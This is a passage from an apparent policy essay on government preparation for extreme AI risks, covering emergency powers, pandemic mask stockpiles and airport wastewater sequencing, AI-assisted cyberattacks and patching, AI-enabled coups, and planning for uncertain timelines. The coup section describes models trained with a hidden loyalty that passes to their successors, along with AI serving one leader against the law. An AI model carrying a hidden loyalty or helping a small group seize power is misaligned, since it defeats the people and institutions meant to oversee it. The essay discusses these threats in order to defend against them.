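Ministers could also abuse such a power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have kept renewing it for more than four decades. In England, the lockdown rules had been in force for over five weeks before the House of Commons voted on them.

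A power to halt AI projects is harder to abuse if it covers every developer above the same level of capability and lapses after, say, 60 days unless the legislature renews it. If the legislature is deadlocked, though, a dangerous project could restart. Precise triggers give officials less room to favour anyone, but companies could avoid them by staying just below the threshold. A loose trigger with a short time limit is probably safer, since a bad decision would last only weeks.

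Governments can do some of this preparation without new laws. Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans for several kinds of extreme AI progress, and war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

### Stockpiles against a pandemic

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND compared the advantages of attackers and defenders in biology. Four of their five comparisons, summarised in Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), favour the attacker. A pathogen spreads faster than people can distribute vaccines. It might cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars to make, while defences cost billions. An attacker can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens or engineer a new one, but defenders have to be ready for all of them. An attacker can also fail and try again. The fifth comparison favours defenders, who have more money, better equipment and open access to science, but this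 advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves.

It is unclear how much AI helps attackers today. Hong and colleagues found that it gave novices no significant benefit in the laboratory, but their trial tested models from mid-2025 and did not appear until February 2026. A government that relied on such trials to decide when to act would always be using old information.

In August 2026 Steph Guerra, lead author of a newer RAND report on AI and biological weapons, still thought that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company said it did not make such abilities generally available in its most capable model.

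If prevention fails, the country has to keep working until a vaccine arrives. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, estimated how long it could do so. They imagined a new, lethal airborne virus and a nearly perfect response, in which everyone stays at home except about 16 million vital workers in the United States. They assumed that infections would still double every 3.43 days, as in China's Hubei province after the first lockdowns in 2020. Starting from one infected person, half the vital workers would be infected after

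3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days.

The US government has an ambitious goal of developing a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a threat and having enough for the whole population 30 days later. Even if it succeeded, half the vital workers would have been infected after 79 days, 51 days before the vaccine arrived. If an attacker infected 1,000 of these workers at once, the same formula gives 44 days.

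Patel and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case, a virus that kills everyone it infects, and they are not confident that such a virus is possible. Their formula also ignores that an outbreak slows as fewer people remain to infect. On the other hand, no real government would respond as well as the one they imagined.

AI could close part of the gap, but mostly by speeding up work that is already fast. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December, so faster design would have saved little time. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that a factory can switch to a new mRNA vaccine by changing only the RNA sequence, but that detecting an attack and getting doses to people are harder.

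Masks could keep vital workers safe while they wait. By Patel and colleagues' formula, the country would last 130 days if infections doubled every 5.7 days instead of every 3.43. They recommend stockpiling enough reusable half-masks for every vital worker, with filters for both inhaled and exhaled air, and equipment to clean the air in their workplaces. Assuming each mask costs $40, one for every worker would cost $640 million. Unlike a vaccine, the same mask works against many airborne pathogens, so the government can buy masks before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker will choose.

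A virus that spreads widely before anyone looks ill would leave even less time. To find one early, Patel and colleagues propose that laboratories sequence genetic material every day from wastewater at ten major international airports and from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. If infections double every 3.43 days, an outbreak found a week earlier would be about a quarter of the size.

Good defences might also discourage attacks. Guerra's report treats them as a deterrent, and War on the Rocks argues that fast vaccines make it hard for an attacker to predict how long a biological weapon will stay effective. That uncertainty would probably deter a state with a military plan more than someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible. The RAND report therefore also recommends making dangerous materials and information harder to obtain. Guerra suggests that only scientists with a legitimate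 need should keep access to the biological data most open to misuse. This could slow useful research, but governments could start with a few datasets.

### Patching software faster than attackers can use it

Cyberattacks better show what happens when AI suddenly helps attackers, because this has already begun. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers were using AI tools, often with cheap open models, that security staff had designed to test their own defences. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

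The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But the attacks were faster than before. An AI agent can find in minutes a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

A week later, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026) describes the test as a simulation of the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that the testers had not planted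 a flaw for the models to find, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now wants organisations to install fixes within hours and connect fewer systems to the internet.

The November findings described what attackers were doing with cheap models, so they are little guide to what the best models could do. If open models are still about four months behind the best closed ones, most organisations may have only a few months before many more attackers can do what the best models already make possible. Some organisations will need much longer to prepare. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A water company may need longer than that just to replace its old control systems.

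AI also helps defenders. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on AI to defend a network by itself.

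The balance could later tip towards defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, found that in simple models of attacks on software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. An invented example shows why. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and attackers find each one with probability s. Defenders are equally skilled, so they find and fix each flaw in time with the same probability. The chance that attackers find at least one flaw that still works is

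1 − (1 − s(1 − s))^20.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that attackers get in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | over 99% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Attackers rarely find flaws when both sides are poor at finding them, or when both are excellent, because defenders then leave almost none to find. The dangerous period is in between, and a fast takeoff might at least shorten it. But the table applies only if organisations install every fix. If both sides find 99% of flaws and organisations install only half the fixes, attackers almost certainly get in. Governments could reduce this risk by paying for spare machines and staff at hospitals and utilities, which could then install fixes without interrupting their services.

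### Preventing a seizure of power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later uses, and the model could pass this loyalty on to its successors. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

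Each route needs its own protection. Governments could require their AI systems to follow the law even when a leader orders otherwise. Independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties, and developers could stop any one person from secretly changing a model's training. Several institutions could share access to the strongest systems. Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools that help branches of government check one another, publishing key information about the AI that governments use, and giving citizens access to AI that can help them detect and contest unlawful uses.

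AI could do much of the auditing, but an AI auditor built by the same company as the model it audits might have the same hidden loyalty. Legislatures would therefore need models from several developers, and staff who could use them.

These limits need to be in place earlier than other protections, because the people they restrain may have the power to block them. A leader loses little by accepting limits on an AI army before it exists, but may fight hard against them afterwards. Legislatures therefore need to set the rules before governments come to depend on AI for policing and defence.

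The European Union has made a start with its AI Act, which has banned social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places since February 2025. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, which a coup would be most likely to involve.

An early arrival of advanced AI would make a coup more likely. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), one contributor guessed the risk of a coup in the United States, assuming the country gained a decisive lead in AI. The estimate was about 22% if AI fully automated AI research by 2027, 10% if by 2035 and 7% if by 2045. These numbers are very rough, but the reasons for the decline are easier to defend. If AI arrived early, takeoff would probably be faster and the country less prepared. Some safeguards don't have to wait for a law. A developer could probably set up secure records of every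 change to a model's training, and let outsiders inspect them, within months.

### Planning without a date

A government that doesn't know when the danger will arrive has to divide its effort between quick preparations and slow ones. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pick a date, so people should plan for a wide range of dates. His median estimate for when AI will transform the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

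Ord warns officials against choosing whichever plausible date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't just because experts think it might not. Waiting for certainty is also a mistake, because by then only crude responses may be left. Ord recommends giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone justifies, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks most governments give early dates too little weight, while specialists in AI risk may already give them too much.

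Ord also defends slow projects. He sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. Anyone persuaded by METR's assessment of Anthropic would probably put the chance higher, which would lower the value of slow projects further.

In a hypothetical example, the danger has a 30% chance of arriving in 1 year, 30% in 5 years and 40% in 15 years under a broad forecast. Under an early forecast, the chances for the same dates are 80%, 10% and 10%.

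| Preparation | Ready after | Fall in risk if ready in time | Average fall, broad forecast | Average fall, early forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted emergency order | 3 months | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Mask stockpile | 2 years | 2 points | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| New law | 6 years | 5 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |

The law is the best of the three options under the broad forecast, even though it is more likely than not to come too late. Under the early forecast, the emergency order is best. A large government can pursue all three, since different people would work on each, but a small group of experts may have to choose.

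Many people deciding which scenario to work on would choose early arrival, because few others are working on it and the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought replies that preventing a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future goes well, and two of its contributors estimated that preventing one would be worth about 30 to 50% more in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. A later date also leaves more time to gather money and staff, which would be two to six times as large after eight years if they grew by 10 to 25% a year.

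Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should probably still focus on early dates, while funders may do more good by preparing for dates around 2035. Both contributors say that slightly different assumptions could have reversed their ranking of the dates. Their ranking also leaves out how likely each date is. If 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, the higher probability outweighs a 50% difference in value. The difference in value also depends on judgements about humanity's long-term future, so it will matter less to a minister mainly concerned with keeping people alive in the next decade.

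Some preparations are worthwhile no matter when extreme AI risks arrive, because they also help with existing problems. Masks and clean air would be useful in an ordinary pandemic, wastewater tests would help doctors find new diseases, and faster software patching would stop many ordinary criminals. Limits on government AI would also protect people from everyday abuses. Emergency plans and drafted legal powers are less useful in normal times, but they cost little and could be ready within months.

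All of these need maintenance. Mask filters expire, and an order that names today's companies and data centres could be useless by 2035, so governments would need to budget for new filters and for staff to keep the plans up to date.
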